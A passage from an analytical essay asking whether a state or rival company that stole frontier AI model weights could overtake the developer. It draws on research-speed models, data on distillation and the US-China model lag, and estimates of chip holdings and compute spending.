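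A single exponent may overstate how fast a thief with very few chips could progress, since some discoveries require large experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, reviewed past advances and found that the largest took a great deal of computing power to develop and validate. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, came from innovations that help more as models grow. Most of the innovations the researchers tested brought small gains that were the same at every size, and together these made up less than 10 percent of the total. A thief with a small cluster might fail to discover the important ideas, and would get less out of them if it stole them.

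The evidence makes an exponent between 0.5 and 1 plausible for automated research, though both bounds involve a good deal of guesswork. Symmetric acceleration requires only a positive exponent and a victim with more research compute than the thief.

### Unequal multipliers

A shared model does not always speed up both sides by the same factor, even if they use it equally well. Suppose two laboratories have the same chips, but the thief's researchers work at half the speed of the victim's. If the stolen model then does all the research on both sides, the thief's speedup is twice the victim's because its own researchers were slower. This raises r from 0.5 to 1, but no further, since both sides now have the same researchers. A thief whose own researchers were better than the victim's would lose that advantage, as DeepCent does.

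The change may be gradual, and a thief with excellent researchers could benefit from them in the meantime. AI Futures Project, however, estimates that 1,000 times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, would speed up progress only 25-fold, and concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent "barely even registers". But on that estimate, each doubling multiplies speed by about 1.4 on average, so four times the talent would make progress about 1.9 times as fast. The first doublings should add more than the average, since computing power is not yet so scarce relative to labour. On the other hand, some of the 25-fold gain comes from the quality of the AI researchers rather than their number, so the gain from number alone is smaller. Still, an advantage of this size could matter a good deal while people do much of the work.

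The victim is probably better at using the model at first, because it has built its tools and working habits around the model and the thief has to build its own. This advantage shrinks as the thief learns, with the model's help. To end up ahead, the thief would have to do something the victim can't or won't do, such as use the model with fewer checks.

### Changing speeds

The formulas also assume constant speeds, although automated research is expected to accelerate. The side that is ahead has a better model, so its research goes faster. In Gan's example, the leader goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and by the end its research is ten times as productive with the same chips. A follower a tenth of that distance behind would do research at only 79 percent of the leader's speed, even with equal computing power. The leader needs about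 15 months for the first half of the distance and only three for the second, so a follower on the same path but three months behind would be just halfway when the leader finished.

Diminishing returns favour the follower, because the leader has already made the easier discoveries and has to look for harder ones. Better models could outweigh this difficulty and make progress accelerate even without more chips or staff. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 percent, based on how much engineers say AI helps them. If that is right, a follower with the same fixed resources as the leader would gradually close the gap in capability. But the estimate is very uncertain, and the effect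 seems to be getting stronger, so it is unclear whether it will reach 15 percent.

A thief with fewer chips won't fall behind without limit if it stays below the threshold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes a model in which progress depends on how fast computing power grows. Halving that rate halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, or cuts it by about 45 percent if the calculation includes human researchers. In a model like this, two countries whose chips increase at the same rate eventually progress at the same rate, even if one has far fewer.

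Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months. If both sides grow at that rate, a thief with a fifth of the victim's chips has as many as the victim had 16 months earlier, and its models will tend to be 16 months behind. A theft could bring it level at once, but it would then fall back towards its old position. The figures of 0.2 and 0.45 describe its relative speed just after the theft, when the two sides are level. As the thief falls behind, its problems get easier compared with the victim's, and its relative speed rises towards 1.

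Neither effect lets the thief overtake the developer. When the two are level, they have equally good models and face equally hard problems, so both effects disappear and the thief moves ahead only if its chips and skill make it faster. That a thief can catch up is therefore little evidence that it can overtake, and the value of r that matters most is its value when the two are level.

### A ceiling on progress

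A slower thief could also catch up if the victim runs out of improvements to make. *AI 2027* gives an example in which ordinary research would reach the limit of algorithmic improvement in five to ten years. With a research multiplier of 100, that would take about 18 to 37 days. A victim that reaches the limit has to stop there, so the thief catches up however slow it is. The thief can't overtake the victim, because both face the same limit.

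The wait could still be long enough to decide the race. If the victim is ten months from the limit, a thief that is two months behind and progresses half as fast reaches it 14 months after the victim. The limit also applies only to algorithms. Once both sides had the best possible algorithms, the side with more chips could train larger models and run more copies of them, so a thief with more chips could take the lead even if the victim had reached the limit first.

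Temporary ceilings seem more likely than a final one. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of model training much faster than others, especially those where results are easy to check. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for instance, can become at most twice as efficient. Progress would come in spurts and then stall until someone solved one of the harder problems. A thief could catch up during a stall, and luck would matter more than in a model with fixed speeds.

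Suppose the next breakthrough comes at random, and each side's chance of finding it first is proportional to its research speed. A thief at 0.45 times the victim's speed would find it first about 31 percent of the time, and a thief at 0.2 times about 17 percent. These odds are much better than constant speeds allow. But the victim would still be faster, so the thief would probably lose its lead unless the race ended soon or the breakthrough was hard to copy.

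### What a thief would have to change

Symmetric acceleration is a strong argument that the stolen model itself gives the thief no lasting advantage over a victim that also has it, but it doesn't establish that the victim has more research compute, uses the model as well, or keeps working at full speed. Each proposed way for the thief to overtake depends on one of these being false. A thief could have more computing power for research if it owns more chips, has fewer customers to serve, or belongs to a country that pools the chips of many companies. Skipping safety work could let it get more out of the same model. A victim that slows down raises the thief's relative speed without the thief doing anything. The argument also assumes that both sides have the same model, which overstates the thief's position once the victim finishes a better one.

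## How long a stolen copy stays useful

A stolen model is most valuable on the day of the theft. The victim is usually already training a successor, and the thief doesn't get that model or anything the victim learns while finishing it. The thief also has to get the copy running, which takes DeepCent about a month in *AI 2027*.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of how fast a stolen copy would become outdated. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a copy that nobody improved would fall 8 points behind in about seven months, a gap similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

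Automated research would shorten the time a stolen copy stays useful, because the victim soon has a better researcher than the one that was stolen. OpenBrain's multiplier on algorithmic progress is 3 with Agent-2 and 25 by August 2027. A thief still using an unimproved Agent-2 in August would make algorithmic progress at about an eighth of OpenBrain's pace, even with as many chips. The thief would therefore have to use the copy to build something better straight away.

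Stealing every new model would keep the thief close behind. Suppose the victim progresses steadily, and the thief steals its best model every four months, takes a month to get each copy running, and then improves it at half the victim's speed until the next copy is running. The thief would then always be one to three months behind. To get ahead, the thief would have to add something the victim lacks, such as a better method for the last stage of training, before the victim's next model is ready.

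Repeated theft may also be impractical. The victim may tighten its security after the first theft, as OpenBrain does. If progress is fast, a thief who needs months to prepare each theft can also steal only a few times before the race is over.

### What a thief can learn from the weights

In a short and admittedly hasty blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that several of the reasons for such a theft are weak. A thief could not make much money by selling access to the model, since the original developer can serve it more cheaply. The thief would also learn little about how to build the next model, since the weights reveal little beyond the architecture. And if free models are only a couple of months behind the best ones, stealing a model that is already on sale gives the thief only a couple of months' advantage over using a free one.

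Banerjee's main exception is a model that the developer uses internally but has not released. If such a model had a research multiplier of 5, a thief could run it to speed up their own research. Banerjee expects this would make it far easier for a lagging country to "leapfrog" its rivals in the race to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work).

A country that stole an automated researcher could overtake every company without one, including the victim's domestic competitors. Overtaking the victim would be harder, because the victim already gets the same speedup from the model. If the two had equal resources, the theft would raise the country's pace of algorithmic progress from a fifth of the victim's to the same pace.

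A model could also contain its maker's secrets if it was trained on internal documents, or if it keeps learning from its work after training. Banerjee thinks a thief could then extract the secrets by asking the model about them. A reader replied that the training data of current models probably doesn't include such secrets. That seems likely for models sold to the public, because customers could ask the same questions. But a company has a reason to include secrets when training an in-house automated researcher, because a model trained on the company's code and records of failed experiments is more useful.

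The developer could avoid this risk by keeping its secrets in a separate store and letting the model look them up while it works. Even if the secrets were in the weights, the thief would need to run experiments to tell real secrets from plausible inventions in the model's output, and the weights would contain nothing about work done after training ended. The secrets would save the thief a good deal of time at first, but they would go out of date like the rest of the copy.

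### Why following is cheaper than leading

Most of the computing power behind a new model goes into finding out how to build it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' total spending on research compute with the cost of the final training runs that produced their released models. The rest went on experiments, generating training data, and models the companies never released. The last column of the table is calculated from the percentages.

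| Company and period | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final training runs | Total spending per dollar of final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

A follower that knew exactly what had worked for OpenAI could go straight to the final training run and spend about a tenth as much. It could learn some of this from publications, rumours, or the behaviour of OpenAI's models. Merely knowing that something is possible helps too. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own within months.

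Real followers save much less. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies well behind the frontier, so Denain and Wu expected them to spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs than OpenAI did. MiniMax did, but Z.ai hardly differs from OpenAI. Even MiniMax spent more than three-quarters of its research compute on other things, and its share for final runs drops to about 12 percent without the training of its video models. With only three companies and wide margins of error, the figures show that exploration takes a lot of compute, but not how much exploration a follower can skip.

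Another measure of the saving is how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the results. An earlier estimate, for pre-training alone, was threefold a year. Critics pointed out that the results for individual capability levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, and that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks. The analyst expected a 20-fold fall overall, with a range from 2 to 200. One critic doubted the method but still predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over a year for one capability level.

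If the training compute needed to match a given model falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's training compute could match that model seven to ten months after it appeared. A thief gets the model sooner than that, and can then benefit from the same decline when it tries to match the model's successor.

A thief that wants to build a model better than any yet built can't save money by copying someone else's results. Once it has caught up with the victim, nobody has run the next experiments, so it has to pay for its own failures. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, it would spend more than nine dollars on exploration for every dollar of final training. Epoch AI therefore treats faster innovation as the only way for a company with few chips to overtake the leaders. Copying the leaders' methods and training on their models' outputs mainly help it catch up, although the money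 it saves can go toward trying to get ahead.

Epoch AI thinks companies with few chips are, if anything, likely to innovate more slowly. A shortage of computing power can push them towards efficient and unusual ideas, as it did at DeepSeek, but companies with more chips can test more ideas. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. A thief that could no longer see the victim's work would face both disadvantages.

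### When knowledge flows only one way

A thief that can still see the victim's unpublished research is in a much stronger position, because it has the victim's discoveries as well as its own, while the victim has only its own.

Suppose the thief does research at 0.4 times the victim's speed, and half of its discoveries are new to the victim. The formula for *r* gives that speed if the thief has equal skill and a fifth of the victim's research compute, and the exponent is about 0.57. For every 10 discoveries the victim makes, the thief makes 4, of which 2 are new. The thief copies the victim's 10 and adds those 2, so its stock of knowledge grows by 12, which is 1.2 times as fast as the victim's.

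More generally, the thief's stock of discoveries grows 1 + *rn* times as fast as the victim's, where *n* is the share of the thief's own discoveries that are new to the victim. The thief's stock therefore grows faster however slow its own research is, as long as it finds something new. This can hold even if both sides accelerate equally, because the thief's advantage comes from information that only it receives.

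Gan, by contrast, measures both sides' progress on a single scale, so a follower that has caught up with the leader has nothing left to copy. The figure of 1.2 is based on the assumption that the two sides make different discoveries. This is true of some research, since a better way to filter training data and a faster way to use chips are both worth having, whichever comes first. Other discoveries build on one another, and the victim, being faster, will usually have made each one before the thief does. So the closer research is to a single sequence of discoveries, the smaller *n* becomes.

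Sharing an automated researcher would probably also reduce *n*, because copies of the same model reading the same results are likely to propose many of the same experiments. The thief could deliberately work on questions the victim has neglected, but the victim may have neglected them because they looked unpromising. If only a tenth of the thief's discoveries were new, its stock would grow 1.04 times as fast as the victim's.

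Delay makes a small advantage like this hard to use. The thief has to steal the new work, understand it, and adapt it to its own chips and code. If this takes two months, a thief progressing 1.2 times as fast as the victim needs ten months to catch up. If only a tenth of its discoveries were new, it would need 50 months.

The victim can also discover the spy and end the access. The thief then returns to its own research, at 0.4 times the victim's speed. After drawing level, the thief needs another ten months to build a lead worth two months of the victim's work. Without access, it would lose that lead in a little over three months.

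A thief that knows more than its victim won't necessarily have better models. With a fifth of the victim's training compute, the thief needs algorithms five times as efficient as the victim's to train an equally good model. If the victim's algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and the thief's progress is 1.2 times as fast, the thief's efficiency advantage grows by only about 25 percent a year. The thief would need more than seven years of uninterrupted access to make up for its shortage of chips.

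If automation gives both sides a research multiplier of 10, algorithms improve ten times as fast, and the seven years shrink to about nine months. A two-month delay in using the victim's work would add ten months. A slower thief could therefore plausibly overtake the victim through continuing access, but its spy would have to stay hidden for well over a year, while the victim has the most reason to look for one.

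*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) describes one long-running theft of secrets. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing thousands of pages of Google's AI trade secrets during 2022 and 2023. Ding boasted of his experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform, which he wanted to copy and improve in China. Documents like those he stole are far smaller than a file of weights, so limits on outgoing data would do little to stop their theft. Banerjee suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too, and may well get more than one chance to steal both. But an insider sees only part of a company's work, and Ding's case is not evidence that any thief has had the nearly complete view that the calculation assumes.

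The thief would also have to keep its own discoveries secret. Chinese AI companies currently publish many of their models and methods, so American developers can learn from them too. A secret state project could stop publishing, but its researchers would then lose whatever they gain from open exchange with one another.

### Distillation and the measured lag

Chinese developers already have limited, continuing access to American models through distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found increasingly sophisticated uses of these outputs, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). CNAS notes that American data centres generate the outputs, so distillation also reduces the work that Chinese developers'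 own chips must do.

This access extends to new models as the developer releases them, unlike a stolen file. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The access is also hard to cut off. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that when Anthropic banned the accounts behind such campaigns, others replaced them within hours.

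But outputs reveal much less than a spy inside the company would. They don't show the experiments that led to the model, and smaller models trained on them gain only part of the original's ability. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 62 percent on a set of hard science questions and one with 1.5 billion scored 34 percent, compared with 71.5 percent for R1. Epoch AI adds that strong reasoning usually also requires a model to learn from its own trial and error, which takes computing power and suitable practice tasks. It tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold shortage of computing power, but not a tenfold one.

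The record of Chinese models fits that guess. Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests that April and found DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind.

The gap has since looked smaller, but its size depends on the test. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) studied Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July. The model was less than two months behind the US frontier on an index weighted towards everyday agent and coding tasks, but four to five months behind on Epoch's index. If the trends continued, Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027 on the first index, but never on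 the second.

The latest measurement is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which covers models whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the best of these was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because the weights did not change. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

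Open-weight models are further behind in hacking, which may matter more to a government. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts that lag at six to seven months in October. Using different tests, Britain's AI Security Institute had measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

All these figures compare models by public release date, so they leave out stronger models that developers have not released. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Mythos Preview at least six weeks before the company announced it. The unreleased models are the relevant ones in a race between automated researchers, and the true American lead is probably longer than the lead measured from public releases.

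Mahmood argues that Chinese models steadily lag American ones by a few months because that is how long it takes to distil an American model and release a Chinese one, and that without distillation the lead might be far longer. Distillation surely contributes, but a chip shortage could produce a similar lag without it. The compute needed to match an existing model falls fast enough that a company with a tenth of the leader's training compute would trail by seven to ten months, close to the average lag that Epoch AI measured. That fall is itself partly due to distillation, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Under either explanation, the follower needs more computing power, or discoveries that the leader lacks, to overtake the leader.

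## Whether a thief could have more computing power

A thief with more chips than its victim could pull ahead even if both sides used the same model equally well. The victim would be a single company, but the thief might be a state that could draw on a whole country's chips. China could therefore have more computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic, even though America has more in total than China.

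### China against America, and against one company

Analysts usually measure AI computing power in H100 equivalents. One equivalent is the peak number of operations per second that Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform. The measure leaves out memory and software, so it is only a rough guide to what a chip can do in practice.

IFP estimated in August 2026 that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang put the ratio at roughly seven in November. The ratio is higher if we count only the chips that companies own. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, while the five biggest American cloud and internet companies owned over 70 percent, about 14 times as much. But that count excludes smuggled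 chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

One Chinese estimate is far more favourable to China. The engineer Wu Hequan put China's share of global computing capacity at 21 percent and the United States' share at 46 percent, about 2.2 times as much (reported in Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). But his figures cover computing capacity in general, which probably includes many machines that are of little use for training leading AI models.

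China looks much stronger compared with a single company. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up chips from every source and estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate estimate in the same newsletter, based on the computing power Chinese models need for training and use, was almost the same. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. By the central estimates, China had about 1.6 times as much computing power as OpenAI.

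The table compares possible thieves with two possible victims, using central estimates for about the end of 2025.

| Possible thief | H100 equivalents | Relative to OpenAI | Relative to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, all sources | 2.8 million | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| China, without rented foreign data centres | 1.8 million | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| China, Chinese chips only | 0.9 million | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | – | 1.5 |
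| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.7 | – |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The figure of 1.6 is very uncertain. Combining the ends of the two ranges gives anything from 0.8 to 3.8. IFP's tenfold ratio also implies a smaller Chinese total, about 9 percent of the world's AI chips if the United States and China have nearly all of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the AI computing power operating worldwide at the end of 2025, so China would have 0.6 to 0.9 times as much as OpenAI. These estimates support only the conclusion that one American company and the whole of China had broadly similar amounts of computing power.

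An advantage of 1.6 times would be enough in the earlier example, where a thief two months behind a victim that was eight months from the finish needed 1.25 to 1.56 times the victim's research compute, depending on the exponent. But China would have a 1.6-fold advantage only if one project could use every Chinese chip, including those now serving customers.

No Chinese company by itself seems to come close to the computing power of a leading US developer. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba, one of the largest, plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026.

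### How the comparison changed in 2026

China's computing power has probably shrunk relative to OpenAI's since the end of 2025. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May implied that OpenAI would roughly quadruple its computing power again in 2026, to about 7 million H100 equivalents.

There seems to be no equally recent count for China, but a generous estimate is possible. In testimony in June 2026, Feith cited an IFP estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips during the year. The upper figure is equivalent to about 400,000 H100s. Huawei had 28 percent of China's market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). If it also supplied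 28 percent of the computing power, Chinese buyers would get about 1.4 million H100 equivalents from all suppliers over the year.

Adding 300,000 smuggled chips, about as many as were smuggled in 2025, brings China's total to roughly 4.6 million, or two-thirds of OpenAI's. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article based on reporting in the *South China Morning Post*, puts rented computing power at about 1 million chips for 2026, but ChinaTalk's total already includes it.

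IFP's tenfold ratio gives a similar answer. If the world's stock tripled again, to about 60 million, and China had a tenth as much as the United States, China would have about 5.5 million. So a Chinese project with access to every chip in the country might have had more computing power than OpenAI a year ago, but probably wouldn't now. It would need roughly another 1.5 to 2.4 million H100s to match OpenAI.

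OpenAI also plans to keep growing, and expected to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027. Twelve gigawatts would run about 11 million H100 equivalents at the efficiency of its 2025 chips, and more with newer ones. OpenAI might miss that target, since its growth depends on continued investment and chip supply. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing faster than the industry, they will eventually use most of the world's AI chips and will have to slow down.

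### Why China has more chips than it can make

IFP estimates that the United States is 50 to 100 times ahead of China in producing AI computing power. The estimate counts chips that American companies design, though TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures many of them. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cited reports that less than half the chips from Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, worked, compared with 90 percent at TSMC using a similar process. Huawei's software was also prone to bugs and crashes, which makes large training runs more expensive.

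Chinese chips' share of their home market nevertheless grew to more than half in 2026, although Nvidia still dominated the training of leading models, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Chinese chips could gain share at home without gaining share worldwide, because export controls have kept many Nvidia chips out of China. Feith said that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

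China's disadvantage is 50 or 100 times in chip production but only about ten times in access to chips, because it also uses chips that it didn't make. ChinaTalk estimates that China gets about 0.46 million H100 equivalents from legal purchases, 0.45 million from smuggling, 0.9 million from Chinese chip designers and 1.03 million from rented foreign data centres. Even the Chinese designs depend partly on foreign factories. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million of the main components of Huawei's 910B chip for front companies, despite export controls. Huawei's later 910C uses two of these components, so that would be enough for nearly all the 1.25 million Huawei chips that ChinaTalk counted.

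Legal chip sales could change the ratio fastest. The American government has approved sales of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind its newest chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that these sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage in the short term. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese laboratories could use such chips to build training clusters as capable as American ones for 50 percent more. A state that badly wanted an AI lead might well pay that, so the number of chips matters more than their age.

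IFP argues that because chips are scarce, each one sold to China is one fewer for American buyers. A sale therefore raises China's computing power and lowers America's. If the United States has ten units of computing power and China has one, moving a single unit cuts the American advantage from 10 times to 4.5 times. Another three and a half units would have to move for China to match the whole United States, but far fewer for it to pass one American company.

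Smuggling is harder to measure. ChinaTalk's model put smuggling in 2025 at 240,000 H100 equivalents until prosecutors revealed the Supermicro case, which raised the estimate to 312,000. The increase was only about 4 percent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, so one more undiscovered case like it would change little, but many could matter. ChinaTalk's 90 percent range for all the chips smuggled by then is about 190,000 to 1.35 million H100 equivalents, and the upper figure would add about half of OpenAI's computing power to China's total.

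Rented data centres are the largest source in ChinaTalk's count and also the least certain. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use them for large training runs, because of delays in sending data over long distances. But according to IFP, the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. By the *South China Morning Post*'s figures, Chinese companies will be renting the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027, nearly three times as many as in 2026. That would be only about a quarter of the 11 million that OpenAI's plans imply.

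A thief might also lose its rented chips when it most needed them. Once American officials discovered the theft, they could press the owners of the data centres to cut off Chinese customers. The thief would also have to put its most valuable secret on someone else's machines. Excluding rented chips, China had only about as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and it has probably fallen well behind since.

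Tighter controls on chips and on the machines that make them could also widen the gap. IFP recommends such controls and thinks they could give the United States access to well over 100 times as much AI computing power as China. At that ratio, China would have about 1 percent of the world's AI computing power, so even a project that used all of China's share would have far less than OpenAI.

### Electricity without enough chips

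Aschenbrenner thought China might outbuild America because it could power a giant data centre more easily. IFP's figures support that premise. China drew level with the United States in electricity generation in 2010. In 2025 it generated more than twice as much and added more than 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity. In the United States, a new transmission project takes about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. New York has paused permits for the largest new data centres, and 14 states are considering moratoriums.

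China doesn't have enough chips to use much of this electricity for AI. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100 equivalents ran on 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. According to Blablová and Rahman's figures, Huawei's 910C does roughly half as much computation per unit of electricity as Nvidia's B300, so suppose that Huawei's chips need twice as much power as OpenAI's for the same computation. All the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would then need less than one gigawatt, even on the upper estimate of its output. If China's new wind and solar plants deliver a fifth of their rated capacity on average, the plants added in a single year could power about 100 times that many chips.

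Data centres' electricity use is also a poor guide to AI computing power. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* estimates that data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in the United States in 2024 and about 140 in China. On these estimates, China's data centres used at least 60 percent as much electricity as America's, although China had a much smaller fraction of America's AI computing power.

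Electricity is a more serious constraint for the United States because it has so many chips to run. Feith's testimony put American output in 2026 at about 6.89 million B300 equivalents. These chips would draw more than 8 gigawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. If companies can't connect them all at home, they can install some abroad, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers. Even if half the year's output sat idle, new American chips would still provide 25 to 50 times as much computing power as new Chinese ones, not counting chips that China bought, smuggled or rented.

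China's electricity supply would become a real advantage if China could get many more chips. It could then run larger numbers of less efficient chips and build new data centres while American companies waited for grid connections. Blablová and Rahman expected China to remain at a substantial disadvantage in computing power for at least the rest of the decade unless export controls eroded or China solved several technical problems in record time. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore stronger for a theft in the 2030s, or if America sells China most of the chips it wants, than for a theft in the next year or two.

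### Criminals, smaller states and rival companies

A criminal group would have far too little computing power to overtake a leading developer. Even if it could spend $500 million a year on chips, an enormous sum for such a group, that would be 1 percent of what OpenAI expected to spend on computing power in 2026. If research speed scales with computing power raised to an exponent between 0.5 and 1, and both devoted the same share of their computing power to research, the group's research would move at 1 to 10 percent of OpenAI's speed. A government that spent $5 billion a year would reach only 10 to 32 percent. Either might do serious damage with a stolen model if it had enough hardware to run it, but both would fall further behind in research.

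Energy-rich states have better prospects. Egan (2025) warns in *Global Compute and National Security* that undemocratic countries with money, energy and flexible regulations could surpass America's computing power if the United States doesn't insist on safeguards. Under an agreement announced in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates plans a five-gigawatt AI campus, and the United States would allow it to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If these were B300s, they would add the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100s a year, compared with the 5 million or so that OpenAI was on course to add in 2026.

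The full campus would have about as much power as forecasters expected OpenAI to have by the end of 2026, so a Gulf state could catch up only if OpenAI's growth slowed or the state imported many more chips. It would need the victim's government to allow those imports, and a theft could end them, although the state might seize chips already on its territory, including those owned by American companies.

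Rival American companies are much closer in size. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much computing power as Anthropic, and Google DeepMind had about 1.3 times as much. If both companies devoted the same share of their computing power to research, a company of OpenAI's size that stole a model from one of Anthropic's size would progress 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as its victim, for an exponent between 0.5 and 1. Nothing public suggests that any of these companies would steal a rival's weights, but several have enough chips to make good use of stolen weights.

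AI developers' relative computing power can change within months. The May forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, which would remove most of OpenAI's advantage. Anthropic has also agreed to rent a SpaceXAI data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents. That is a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025 and about half of what SpaceXAI had.

Google could gain the largest advantage of any single company. It had roughly 4 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, more than twice OpenAI's total and over three times Anthropic's. DeepMind probably used less than half of them, because about half went to Google's cloud business and others ran services such as recommendations. Google could give DeepMind more, but only by taking chips from its other businesses or from customers, including Anthropic.

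A company that stole a model from a rival in its own country would also be subject to that country's courts and government. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, often from the same suppliers, and a supplier might stop serving a company caught using a stolen model. The thief could therefore be sure of keeping its advantage in chips only if the theft stayed secret.

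## How much of the victim's computing power goes to customers

A leading AI company uses many of its chips to serve customers. A thief with no customers could use every chip for research, so comparing total computing power overstates the victim's advantage. If the victim has five times as many chips as the thief but uses 40 percent of them to serve customers, it has only three times as many for research.

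If both sides use the stolen model equally well, this raises the thief's relative speed, r, from 0.20 to 0.33 when the exponent on research compute is 1, and from 0.45 to 0.58 when it is 0.5. The thief is still much slower than the victim. But a thief with as many chips as this victim would have 1.67 times the victim's research compute and move 1.29 to 1.67 times as fast, closing a two-month gap in three to seven months. A thief without customers needs only 60 percent of the victim's chips to match its research compute, because the victim devotes 60 percent of its chips to research.

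### What developers spend on research and on customers

The evidence on how AI developers split computing power between research and customers comes mostly from financial records. OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2024 was $6.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). About $5 billion of that went to research, leaving nearly $2 billion for customers. The bill rose to $16.3 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about half went to research and half to customers.

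Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. Epoch AI infers the cost of serving customers from the company's reported gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. The margin was 40 percent on revenue of $4.5 billion, so those costs came to $2.7 billion. Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative. The $2.7 billion may overstate the computing power that customers used, because direct costs can include other things.

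Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus it filed in October for its planned stock-market listing. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

| Developer and period | Research | Customers | Research share |
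|---|---|---|---|
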